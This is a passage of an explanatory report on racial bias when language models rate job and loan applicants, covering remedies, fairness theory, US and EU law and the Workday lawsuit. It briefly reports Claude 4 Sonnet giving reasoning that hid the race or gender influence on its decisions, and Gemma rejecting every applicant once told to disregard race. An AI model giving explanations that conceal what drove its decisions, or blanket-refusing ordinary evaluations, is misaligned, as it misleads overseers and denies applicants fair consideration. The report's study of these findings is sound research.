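A model may also respond to what a name suggests besides race. When Salinas and colleagues asked GPT-4 what to offer for a house, its answers sometimes placed a White seller in an area with a higher price per square foot. Adding a description of the house created a racial gap that the shorter prompt had not produced, although the description should have left less to infer. Neighbourhood affects a house's price, so GPT-4 was using the name to infer a relevant fact. A model that rates résumés could similarly use a name to infer someone's schooling.

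These inferences are difficult to separate from a response to race itself, but Karvonen and Marks offer an indirect test. To résumés without names, they added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured alumni of the Black colleges. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but that alone probably didn't cause the gap, because erasing the models' internal signal for race, with a method described below, removed most of it. The test isn't conclusive, because the signal may include other things that a model associates with Black and White people, such as class.

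### How a name can change a summary

A name can also affect a rating indirectly, if one model summarises the résumé and another rates the summary. *Bias in the Tails* tested this with 982,656 summaries by four models, based on 1,073 invented résumés covering 232 job titles. Each résumé appeared under eight different names, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth assessing the applicant's fit for a real job advertisement. The models were told to refer to the applicant neutrally, and nearly all the summaries left out the name.

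Names hardly affected the factual sentences or how positive the wording was, but they sometimes changed what the assessment emphasized. Llama's assessment of one chief executive candidate included "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's. A program that scores how active and self-directed a person sounds gave these sentences 0.08 and 0.90 out of 1. Differences this large were rare and occurred mostly in the three open models. GPT-4o-mini's wording varied only slightly more between names than between two runs with the same name.

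GPT-4o-mini and Gemma then acted as judges and rated each applicant's fit from 1 to 10. The table shows how often the highest and lowest of the eight ratings differed by at least two points, using summaries that Gemma wrote:

| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé with the name | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Assessment sentence only | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| Whole summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

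Rating only the assessment sentence removed the consistent racial gaps but made large differences more than twice as common. Ratings of the whole summary were about as stable as ratings of the résumé.

Names caused only part of this instability. Among the résumés with unusually sharp differences in assessment between names, 72% to 88% also had them between two runs with the same name. The ratings in the table include this variation, so they overstate the effect of names. Race does seem to contribute, because sharp differences were more common between names of different races than between names of the same race in seven of eight comparisons.

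This overlap also suggests that an employer could have the model write every summary twice and ask a person to review the cases where the wording differs sharply. According to the study, this would catch roughly three quarters of the résumés most sensitive to the name. It would double the cost of the summaries, but the employer wouldn't need to know anyone's race.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

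In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues tested short invented scenarios with yes-or-no answers and found that telling the model not to let race or gender influence its decision greatly reduced the gaps. When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" before each of its two answers about mortgages, the gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 points to 0.14.

The interest rate is the closest thing to a numerical rating in these tests of instructions, because the model chose from 15 rates between 3% and 10%, spaced half a point apart. A gap of 0.35 points is equivalent to moving seven in ten Black applicants up one step, and a gap of 0.14 points is equivalent to moving nearly three in ten. The instruction adds only a few words to each request, but Bowen and colleagues don't suggest that the same wording would work for every task.

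Telling a model to ignore race can also fail. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave two small open models short applicant profiles for 40 jobs. They measured how much decisions varied by race for people with the same qualifications, on a scale from 0 to 50. Gemma 2B started at 8.6. Telling it not to discriminate raised this to 20.3. Telling it that race was very important to disregard lowered it to zero, but only because Gemma then rejected every applicant. Llama 3.2 3B instead accepted nearly everyone. Both changes would look like successes if only the racial gap were reported.

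Larger models follow instructions better, but their fairness can still depend on the rest of the prompt. Karvonen and Marks tested four instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. On average, the instructions left almost no gap in simple hiring prompts. When the prompt also described Meta as the employer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash still accepted Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones. Asking the models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

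Instructions can also change decisions for everyone. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B on 65 yes-or-no decisions about loans, promotions and the like. They compared each answer with the model's answer to the same scenario without any mention of race or gender. The table shows the average distance between the two in logits, a scale based on the odds of answering yes:

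| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a version without them, shown in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 1.34 logits multiplies or divides the odds of a yes by about 3.8, and one of 3.85 logits by about 47. Even the larger change may not affect the decision if one answer was already nearly certain. For example, dividing the odds by 47 lowers a 99.97% chance of a yes only to about 98.5%.

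Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. Christian and Mazor treat this distance as a loss of decision quality, but it includes any effect the edit has on all groups, as does the difference from the original résumé in other studies, so it does not measure a racial gap. The preferences for particular groups mostly shrank with the first three instructions, although both models still favoured Black people. With the instruction in the last row of the table, race no longer had a significant effect, but the answers were far from the blind ones. That instruction therefore made the groups more equal but also changed how readily the model said yes, which would matter to an employer with a fixed number of places.

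In Christian and Mazor's test, instructions mostly reduced an existing preference for Black people. This is evidence against the idea that instructions push a model towards Black applicants, which could have explained why they worked for mortgages and failed in realistic hiring prompts. Such a push would cancel a penalty in lending and increase an advantage in hiring. Karvonen and Marks used an instruction in every realistic hiring prompt, so a better test would run those prompts with and without it.

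### Asking for reasons

Employers may ask a model to explain its ratings, partly to expose or prevent bias. Tan and colleagues tested how explanations affect scores from 1 to 100. For each of 18 models, they measured how often each group's résumés received the top score for a job, then calculated the difference between the highest and lowest rates. When the models gave a short explanation before the score, the average difference rose from 6.3 percentage points to 7.2. The difference shrank for some models and grew for others, with no significant overall direction, which suggests that explanations don't reliably help.

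Written explanations also don't reliably reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the race or gender signal changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so an employer reading it would have seen no sign of bias. Asking for explanations also makes each request slower and more expensive, because the model writes more text for each applicant.

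### Giving the model a number to start from

Salinas and colleagues found that including a relevant number in the prompt often removes the gap. When the prompt gave a guide price of $500 for a bicycle, GPT-4 suggested almost identical offers for all groups, probably because it could adjust that price instead of guessing one from the seller's name. Details without a number reduced the gaps for bicycles and cars but not for houses.

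The results were similar for the other five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. The models estimated prices, salaries, draft positions and chances of winning, so the remedy is untested on ratings of applicants. The closest equivalent would be to include the applicant's score on a work test. The employer would have to run that test, and any bias in the score would carry over to the rating. The study's hiring prompts had the same risk. They included the applicant's previous salary, so an applicant whom one employer had underpaid because of race could get a lower offer from the next.

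### Removing names, and what remains

Deleting names takes almost no effort and prevents the model from reacting to them. But other details can still reveal race, as the colleges did in Karvonen and Marks's test. In mortgage applications without names or stated race, Bowen and colleagues found gaps between applicants from cities with larger and smaller Black populations.

The best evidence on ratings comes from Tan and colleagues' test with anonymised Singapore résumés, where details such as languages and hobbies produced the 6.3-point difference in top scores. Noise inflates this kind of difference, but the 18 models agreed fairly well on the order of the groups, which noise wouldn't produce.

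Removing languages made ethnicity much harder to infer. On résumés with none of the other details, it lowered Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from about 0.97 to 0.13, where 1 is perfect. An employer could delete languages as well, but they are a real qualification for some jobs. The other details are harder to dismiss as irrelevant than a name is. Membership in a robotics club, for instance, may reflect an applicant's technical interests.

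A study of German résumés found much less leakage of ethnicity. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen models write résumés from 30 anonymous job-seeker profiles, each under 40 German or Turkish names. They then deleted the names and contact details, neutralised gendered job titles, and trained a simple word-counting program to guess what kind of name the model had seen. A random guess would be right 50% of the time:

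| Model that wrote the résumé | Gender guessed correctly | German or Turkish guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |

The clues to gender were subtle. All three models were more likely to use *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a specialist, in résumés written under women's names. A name can therefore affect an application even if the employer later deletes it, because it may already have influenced the résumé's wording. Applicants who use a chatbot to write a résumé can avoid this by leaving their name out of the prompt.

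The near-random guesses for ethnicity may understate how much a résumé can reveal. The original profiles contained no information about ethnicity, so only details that the models invented could reveal it. Real applicants list the languages they speak and the places where they have lived and studied. The program also relied on very few words and might have missed clues that a language model would notice, such as the mention in some résumés that Turkish was the applicant's mother tongue. The study didn't have a model rate the résumés, so it doesn't show whether the leaked information would affect a score.

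### Consulting a copy that can't see race

A model can't reliably ignore someone's race after reading it, but it can consult a fresh copy of itself that hasn't seen that information. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B a tool for doing this. The model removes race and gender from the scenario, sends the rewritten prompt to the copy, reads the copy's answer and then makes its own decision.

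The models rarely used the tool without being told to. When instructed to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%. When instructed not to discriminate, they almost never consulted one. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race in its messages to the copy, but Qwen did about 8% of the time, and both often used pronouns that revealed gender.

Christian and Mazor therefore tested the final step separately by giving each model an answer from a copy of itself that had received a properly edited scenario. Both models usually adopted that answer. Their decisions no longer significantly favoured any group, and they were closer to the blind answers than under any other remedy in the study.

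Consulting a copy takes at least one extra request per decision, which adds cost and delay. A college or language left in the rewritten prompt could also still signal race to the copy. An employer who only needs a rating could skip the first step and send the edited application directly to a model. Consulting a copy makes more sense when the main model needs the name for something else, such as writing to the applicant. The test used yes-or-no answers, but a copy could return a score just as easily.

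### Editing the model's internal signal for race

The most technical remedy changes the activations themselves. Karvonen and Marks gave a model matched prompts about Black and White people and averaged its activations for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction for race, much like the direction for expertise in Fuentes and Mueller's study. They then set every applicant to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

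*edited activations = activations − (position along the race direction − midpoint) × race direction*

Suppose prompts about White people average 3 along this direction and prompts about Black people average −1. The edit moves every applicant to the midpoint, 1, and leaves all other directions unchanged. The model can still use an applicant's experience and skills but can no longer distinguish applicants by their position along this direction. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender and applied both edits to every word and every layer of the model.

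They tested the method on four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Mistral Small 24B had favoured Black candidates by 11 percentage points in the prompt about Meta, even when told not to discriminate. After the edit, racial gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5 points across the models and prompts tested. The directions came from short invented scenarios, but they also worked on real résumés and on the college test, where no name signalled race.

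An earlier edit by Nguyen and Tan was less reliable. They searched Gemma 2B for a larger set of directions, 500 out of 2,048, that changed decisions in the same way as changing the name. Replacing each applicant's position along these directions with the average across applicants reduced racial variation in decisions by 37% to 57%. But directions learned from one prompt often failed when the wording changed or the prompt stated race outright. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and a different method, so it isn't clear which made their edit more reliable.

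Editing can damage a model's other abilities. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scores fell by between 0.1 percentage points (Mistral Small 24B) and 3.7 points (Gemma-3 12B). Where there was little bias to begin with, editing changed the overall acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. The main practical obstacle is that employers can edit only models they run themselves, not those they use through a commercial service such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

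Karvonen and Marks tested only yes-or-no decisions and only Black and White applicants. Their method uses a single midpoint between two groups, so it doesn't directly cover Hispanic or Asian applicants, who would need further directions. Testing the method on ratings would be simple, because the edit happens before the model writes its answer. A researcher could have the same edited model score résumés from 0 to 100 and check whether the racial gap shrinks while the scores still separate strong applicants from weak ones.

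## When does a gap in ratings count as bias or discrimination?

A racial gap shows that names affected a model's ratings. Calling the gap bias adds the moral judgment that the applicants should have been rated equally, and calling it discrimination in the legal sense adds the claim that the law forbids it. Hardly anyone disputes the moral judgment when two résumés are identical except for the name. People disagree more when race may have shaped the rest of the résumé, or when the gap favours a minority group. A model can also reject one group far more often without reacting to names at all.

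### From a changed name to a biased model

Suppose a model gives a résumé 78 points under the name Emily Walsh and 76 under Lakisha Washington. Someone who concludes that the model unlawfully discriminates against Black applicants is relying on all of these claims:

1. The difference is larger than the usual difference between two White names or two runs of the same prompt.
2. The model reacted to race, and not only to class or something else that the names suggest.
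3. The two applicants should have received the same rating.
4. The difference costs someone something, such as an interview.
5. The law forbids it.

A good test can check whether the difference is noise and whether race explains it, but it can't establish that the ratings should have been equal. Researchers rarely argue for that claim because it seems obvious for names, which have no bearing on how well someone does a job. It is less obvious for other cues. The "racial experience" text in *FAIRE* changed what the applicant had done, so a different rating might have been fair. Whether a gap affects the outcome also depends on the employer's threshold. Lakisha would miss the interview because of the two-point gap if the threshold were 77, but not if it were 70.

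Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that many never explained which behaviour was harmful, to whom or why. They distinguish allocational harms, where a system distributes jobs or credit unfairly, from representational harms, where it stereotypes or demeans a group. Thirty of the papers cited allocational harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. The survey predates today's models, and tests of hiring ratings are much closer to actually allocating jobs than most of the work it covered. But the same criticism still applies to a paper that calls a 0.05-point gap bias without considering whether anyone would lose an interview because of it.

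### Counterfactual fairness asks for more than a name swap

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, defined a fair prediction as one that would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group. Formally, a predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every possible rating *y* and every other race *a′*,

*P(Ŷ under race a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ under race a′ = y | X = x, A = a)*

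Here Ŷ is the rating, A is the person's race, whose actual value is *a*, and X is everything else in the file. Both sides have the same condition after the bar because they describe the same person. To calculate the right-hand side, a researcher first uses the file to estimate the person's background traits that race did not affect, such as diligence. The researcher then changes the person's race, works out how the rest of the file would have differed, and has the model rate the new file.

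A name swap leaves out the step of working out how the rest of the file would have differed. Take a model that ignores names and gives every applicant 50 points plus 5 for each year of experience. A Black applicant has four years, but would have had six if an earlier employer had not turned her down because of her race:

| | Name | Experience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual application | Black | 4 years | 70 |
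| Name swap | White | 4 years | 70 |
| Full counterfactual | White | 6 years | 80 |

The model passes the name test with a gap of zero and fails counterfactual fairness by ten points.

Strictly applied, this definition would rule out using most of a résumé. Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is fair if it uses only information that race does not influence, but race can influence schooling, jobs and addresses. They also mention versions of the definition that permit some of these influences. An employer might accept experience as a fair basis for a rating, regardless of how the applicant got it, and object only to the direct influence of the name. On that view, the name test measures the right thing. But the view is a moral position, and someone who thinks employers should correct for past discrimination will reject it.

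The narrower test is also more practical because swapping a name requires far fewer assumptions. The full counterfactual depends on a model of how race affects education and work, since nobody can observe the résumé an applicant would have had as a member of another race. Two researchers with different models could reach different verdicts on the same rating.

### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

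Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues against the usual account of these experiments, which treats race like a drug that a researcher can give to one of two otherwise identical patients. If race is a social category, built up through slavery, segregation and immigration law, it also affects what other facts about a person mean. For example, a degree from Howard University, a historically Black college, suggests something different about a White applicant than about a Black applicant. Two résumés that are identical except for the racial cue therefore don't describe applicants who differ only in race.

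Kohler-Hausmann still accepts that such experiments can provide evidence of discrimination, but because people widely agree that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, not because the experiment has isolated the effect of race. In one of the article's comparisons, a decision-maker who rejected people with freckles would be acting irrationally, but would not be committing the same kind of wrong as racial discrimination. The difference lies in the history and social meaning of race, which the experiment doesn't measure.

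Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that a name experiment only needs to change a signal of race, not race itself, and measure the response. Similarly, to find out whether authenticity raises a painting's price, a researcher could tell buyers that a genuine painting is a forgery and see how much less they offer. This works because such labels are normally reliable, and a name experiment works because certain names normally indicate race. Weinberger agrees that such experiments can't explain why racial discrimination is wrong, but argues that they can detect unequal treatment once people have decided which categories deserve protection.

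This reply justifies the name test but leaves open what the names convey. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that perceiving someone's race often includes assumptions about class or criminal record. If so, a researcher who picks Black and White names that suggest the same income has removed part of the perception of race, not just a confounding factor. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state what they count as part of race and what treatment they consider fair, but they don't conclude that testing is impossible. For a language model, it makes sense to report results both for names matched on class and for unmatched names.

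Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, try to keep the causal account while accepting that race is socially constructed. They treat race as a summary of more specific features, just as "red" covers crimson and scarlet. Changing an object from red to blue requires changing its exact shade, and changing an applicant's race likewise requires changing some specific features. The researcher must specify which ones, and different choices can lead to different verdicts on the same decision.

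The dispute matters little for résumés that differ only in the name Emily or Lakisha, since both sides would treat a reliable gap between them as evidence of discrimination. It matters much more for the test in which Karvonen and Marks replaced Georgetown or Emory with Howard or Morehouse. That test varied race if a college is part of how race appears on a résumé, but if a college is a qualification, it varied the applicant's merits and a gap might be justified.

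### A model that never sees a name

Deleting race from the data doesn't guarantee a fair result. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to prefer them. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. The insurer overcharges them even though it never looks at race. In a simple linear model, adding race to the formula fixes this, because the formula can then subtract the part of the preference for red that is unrelated to driving.

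The same can happen in hiring. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White applicants are equally able, and a model that isn't shown their names gives each of them 78 points, plus 5 for anyone who lists rowing as a hobby. Thirty of the White applicants and five of the Black ones list it, so Black applicants average 1.25 points less. If the threshold is 80, 30 White applicants pass and only five Black ones do. A name test would show no gap, because an applicant who lists rowing gets 83 under any name. Rowing is a proxy here, a detail that stands in for race without the model needing to infer anyone's race.

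Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs of identity from Texas teaching applications changed the relative pass rates of the racial groups very little, so an employer can't assume that hiding names will equalise pass rates. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race quite accurately from the redacted files. This doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 used proxies for race, since real differences in the applications could produce the same pass rates.

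### When opposite errors cancel out

A model can treat individuals unequally even when its average racial gap is zero. In the test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini had almost no average gap, but it gave different answers to the two applicants in 7.4% of pairs. It favoured the White name in about half of those pairs and the Black name in the other half.

There are two possible explanations, and they differ morally. The model may have been inconsistent for reasons unrelated to names, so each profile had the same chance of a yes under either name. Its decisions would then be arbitrary but would satisfy counterfactual fairness with respect to names, because the definition compares probabilities, not single answers. Alternatively, the model may have favoured Black names for some jobs or profiles and White names for others. Many applicants would then lose out because of their names, even though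 the two groups had equal results overall. Running each pair many times would show which explanation is right.

### Gaps that favour minority applicants

Many recent models rate Black applicants slightly higher than White ones. Gao and colleagues consider this as unfair as the opposite gap, because a screening tool should treat people equally regardless of race. A White applicant who loses an interview because of their name loses it for a reason unrelated to the job, and probably had no part in any earlier discrimination.

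The opposing argument is that the same résumé can mean different things for different applicants. In the earlier example, discrimination had deprived a Black applicant of two years of experience, and a bonus of ten points would give her the rating she would otherwise have had. Kusner and colleagues argue for removing the effects of historical bias from predictions in this way. A preference in screening might also offset discrimination at a later stage, for instance by a manager who invites fewer Black applicants to interviews. Kohler-Hausmann argues that even if race changed an applicant's chances of university admission, that alone doesn't settle whether the university committed a discriminatory wrong.

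These reasons support a deliberate correction, and a model's accidental preference is a poor substitute for one. Nobody has matched the size of the preference to any measured disadvantage. It gives the same kind of help to an applicant who lost nothing as to one who lost years of work, and a Black applicant called Benjamin Brown may get no help because the name doesn't signal race. The preference is also unreliable, since models that favoured Black names in hiring tests come from the same period as models that penalised Black borrowers in a mortgage test. People who support compensating for past discrimination therefore have good reason to oppose leaving it to a model.

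### Unequal treatment and unequal impact in US law

The main federal law is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It covers both disparate treatment, where an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of race, and disparate impact, where a selection method disproportionately excludes one group, whatever the employer intended. The employer can defend such a method by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business, but may still lose if a less harmful alternative was available.

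A name test closely resembles the legal test for unequal treatment. In a 2020 sex discrimination decision that Mossé and colleagues quote, the Supreme Court said the test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". But a name test usually measures an average over fictitious applicants, while a plaintiff has to show what happened in a particular case. The plaintiff also has to prove intent, and it is unclear how that requirement applies to an employer who relied on a model without knowing that names affected its ratings.

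The law on unequal treatment protects White applicants as well as minority applicants. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman claimed that her employer had passed her over for a promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation. Because she belonged to a majority group, lower courts had required her to provide extra evidence that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. The same statute also covers race, so a White applicant who challenges a preference for Black names faces the same standard of proof as a Black applicant who challenges a preference for White names.

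Employers also have little legal room to offset one racial preference with another. Since 1991, Title VII has banned them from adjusting scores on employment tests by race, so adding two points to every Black applicant's rating would be risky even if swapping names in the prompt had shown a two-point penalty. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not justify a written test that disproportionately excluded Black candidates by promoting enough of the Black candidates who passed. The Court has allowed some voluntary plans to correct marked racial imbalances in a workforce, but a preference in a model's ratings that the employer never chose is unlikely to count as one.

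### The four-fifths rule

Federal guidelines from 1978 include a rule of thumb for spotting unequal impact. It uses the adverse impact ratio:

*adverse impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group*

If 60 of 100 White applicants and 36 of 80 Black applicants pass, the rates are 60% and 45%, and the ratio is 45/60 = 0.75. A ratio below four-fifths (0.80) is a warning sign but doesn't prove a violation, because the employer may be able to justify the method and a small sample can produce a low ratio by chance. A ratio above 0.80 doesn't guarantee that the method is lawful either.

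The ratio depends heavily on how selective the employer is. Here are the ratios for two experiments on employers, one model and an invented case:

| Decision-maker | White rate | Black rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers, Bertrand and Mullainathan | 9.65% | 6.45% | 0.67 |
| Employers, Kline and colleagues | 25.1% | 23.0% | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Gao and colleagues | about 92% | about 90% | 0.98 |
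| Invented employer that picks very few | 5% | 3% | 0.60 |

The last three rows all have a gap of about two percentage points, but only the most selective employer's ratio falls below four-fifths. The employers in the study by Kline and colleagues clearly treated Black names worse on average, yet they would pass the four-fifths test. So would all 14 models that Gao and colleagues tested. The lowest ratio is about 0.93, for Llama-3.1-8B, which selected the White group less often.

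These ratios come from matched profiles, so they reflect only the effect of names. The rule applies to actual applicants, whose files differ in other ways. In the rowing example, names have no effect, but the ratio is 5/30, or 0.17. An employer therefore needs both a name test and a comparison of actual selection rates.

### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and a public summary of the results. The auditor calculates impact ratios by race and sex. Gaebler and colleagues point out that the law doesn't require employers to act on a disparity, and that employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months.

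For tools that return a score, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This works badly with a short rating scale. In the Texas applications, GPT-3.5's median rating was 4 out of 5, so an audit under these rules would count only the applicants who got a 5. White applicants were less likely than others to get a 5 but more likely to get at least a 4, and the audit would not show the second difference.

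According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), the state comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement had been ineffective, citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of the published audits. The city has agreed to most of the recommended changes. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

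### The Workday lawsuit

The most closely watched US case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. His federal claims of unequal impact by race, disability and age are all going ahead, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. On June 22, 2026, the judge also allowed claims under California law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the software there. She dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

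Workday sells software and doesn't make the hiring decisions, so it was unclear whether it could be liable. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court held that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers because they had plausibly handed over to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. If the reasoning holds, a company that sells a language model's ratings of applicants may also be directly liable for them.

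The more than 15,000 people often mentioned in news reports on the case joined the age claim, not the race claim. In November 2026, Workday asked the court to split that group into individual lawsuits, and Mills reports that the hearing is set for March 9, 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the public may learn little from the company's own tests.

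Name tests of chatbots are only indirect evidence in a case like the one against Workday. The plaintiffs have to show that Workday's own tools disproportionately excluded a protected group, which depends on how real applicants fared. The tools could have done so even if they showed no gap between names in a test.

### Federal retreat and new state laws

The federal government has largely stopped pursuing claims of unequal impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump told the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, to stop using the theory in an April 2025 executive order. But Congress wrote unequal impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. Applicants can still sue, as Mobley has done, but they now get little federal help.

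Some states have moved in the opposite direction:

| State | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Illinois | Since January 2026, employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions. The law also forbids using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. |
| Connecticut | Since October 2026, employers can't defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of an automated tool. Further duties to notify applicants begin in October 2027. |
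| Colorado | In May 2026, the state replaced its 2024 law on high-risk AI with a new one. |

The Connecticut law gives employers a modest reason to run tests like those in the research. Mills explains that the state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing when reviewing a complaint. But testing doesn't automatically protect an employer, and a name test alone would be weak evidence against a complaint about proxies.

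### The European Union's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act regulates AI recruitment systems before anyone has to prove harm. It classifies them as high risk, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Gao and colleagues note that such systems need continued monitoring and a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. Developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and people must be able to oversee the system and override its output. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

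The Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule and sets no limit on the size of a racial gap in ratings. Separate EU equality law bans direct and indirect racial discrimination in employment, which roughly correspond to unequal treatment and unequal impact, respectively. A recruitment tool could therefore meet the Act's technical requirements and still expose an employer to a discrimination claim.

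## Do the tests predict what happens to real applicants?

The tests predict only part of what happens to real applicants. A counterfactual test measures how much a racial cue changes a score. Whether a real applicant gets an interview also depends on who else applied, which system the employer uses, the score it requires and what a recruiter does with the result. No published study seems to have followed real applicants through this whole process when a language model rated their résumés. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of screening software and from an experiment on how people use recommendations.

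### From a score to an interview

Suppose 1,000 Black applicants apply through a system in which their names alone push 2% of them below the threshold. If a quarter of those who pass get an interview, then

*interviews lost because of the name = 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 5*

Suppose the model also favors details that are rarer in these applicants' files, which lowers their pass rate by another 10 percentage points. They would lose 25 more interviews, and a name test would detect none of that loss. A recruiter who reads the rejected applications might advance some of these people, but might miss them if shown only a model's summary of each résumé, since the name can change the summary too.

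### How many employers let a language model score people?

Probably only a minority of US firms use AI for hiring, though no survey gives an exact share. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, used a representative Census Bureau survey and found that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The most common functions were sales and marketing, strategy and IT, so fewer than 18% used it for hiring. But large firms use AI more, and the 18% employ about 32% of workers. The figure also misses some informal use by employees at firms that haven't adopted AI, so it might not count a recruiter who pastes résumés into a chatbot.

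*The State of AI in HR 2026* has the best figure on AI use in recruiting. It reports a December 2025 survey by SHRM, a professional association for HR staff, of its research panel. Of the respondents, 27% worked for organisations that used AI in recruiting, and 39% for organisations that used it somewhere in HR. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it in HR. SHRM didn't weight the answers to represent all employers. Many uses were routine, such as scheduling interviews or extracting details from résumés. Matching candidates with jobs, which is closer to rating them, was among the more advanced uses.

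*When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel* (Liu, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) also found only modest use of AI among New Jersey employers. Employers used it most commonly to find candidates and least commonly to collect and assess information about them. They used it more for non-managerial jobs than for managerial ones.

Companies that sell résumé help report much higher figures. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions, and Resume Genius found that 87% of hiring managers use it somewhere in recruitment. These surveys ask people who work in hiring, not a representative sample of firms, and "AI" can mean anything from a chatbot to a scheduling tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) gives an even higher figure, that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms,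 but it comes from a 2021 report, which predates ChatGPT.

None of these figures covers only language models that score people. In one survey included in a Federal Reserve comparison (2026), firms using AI of any kind employ 78% of workers, while firms using generative AI or language models employ 54%. The share of organisations that use a language model to score applicants is therefore probably below SHRM's 27%, although it may be higher among the large employers that receive many of the applications.

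### Four million applications through one vendor

The largest study of real screening decisions covers programs that score applicants on how they play online games, not language models that rate résumés. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from the company pymetrics on 3.4 million applicants, who sent 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a program to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. The program then gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5.

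Across all positions, the programs recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But US guidelines apply the rule to individual jobs, so Bommasani and colleagues also tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests:

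| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
| Share of those positions with adverse impact | 10.62% | 5.32% |
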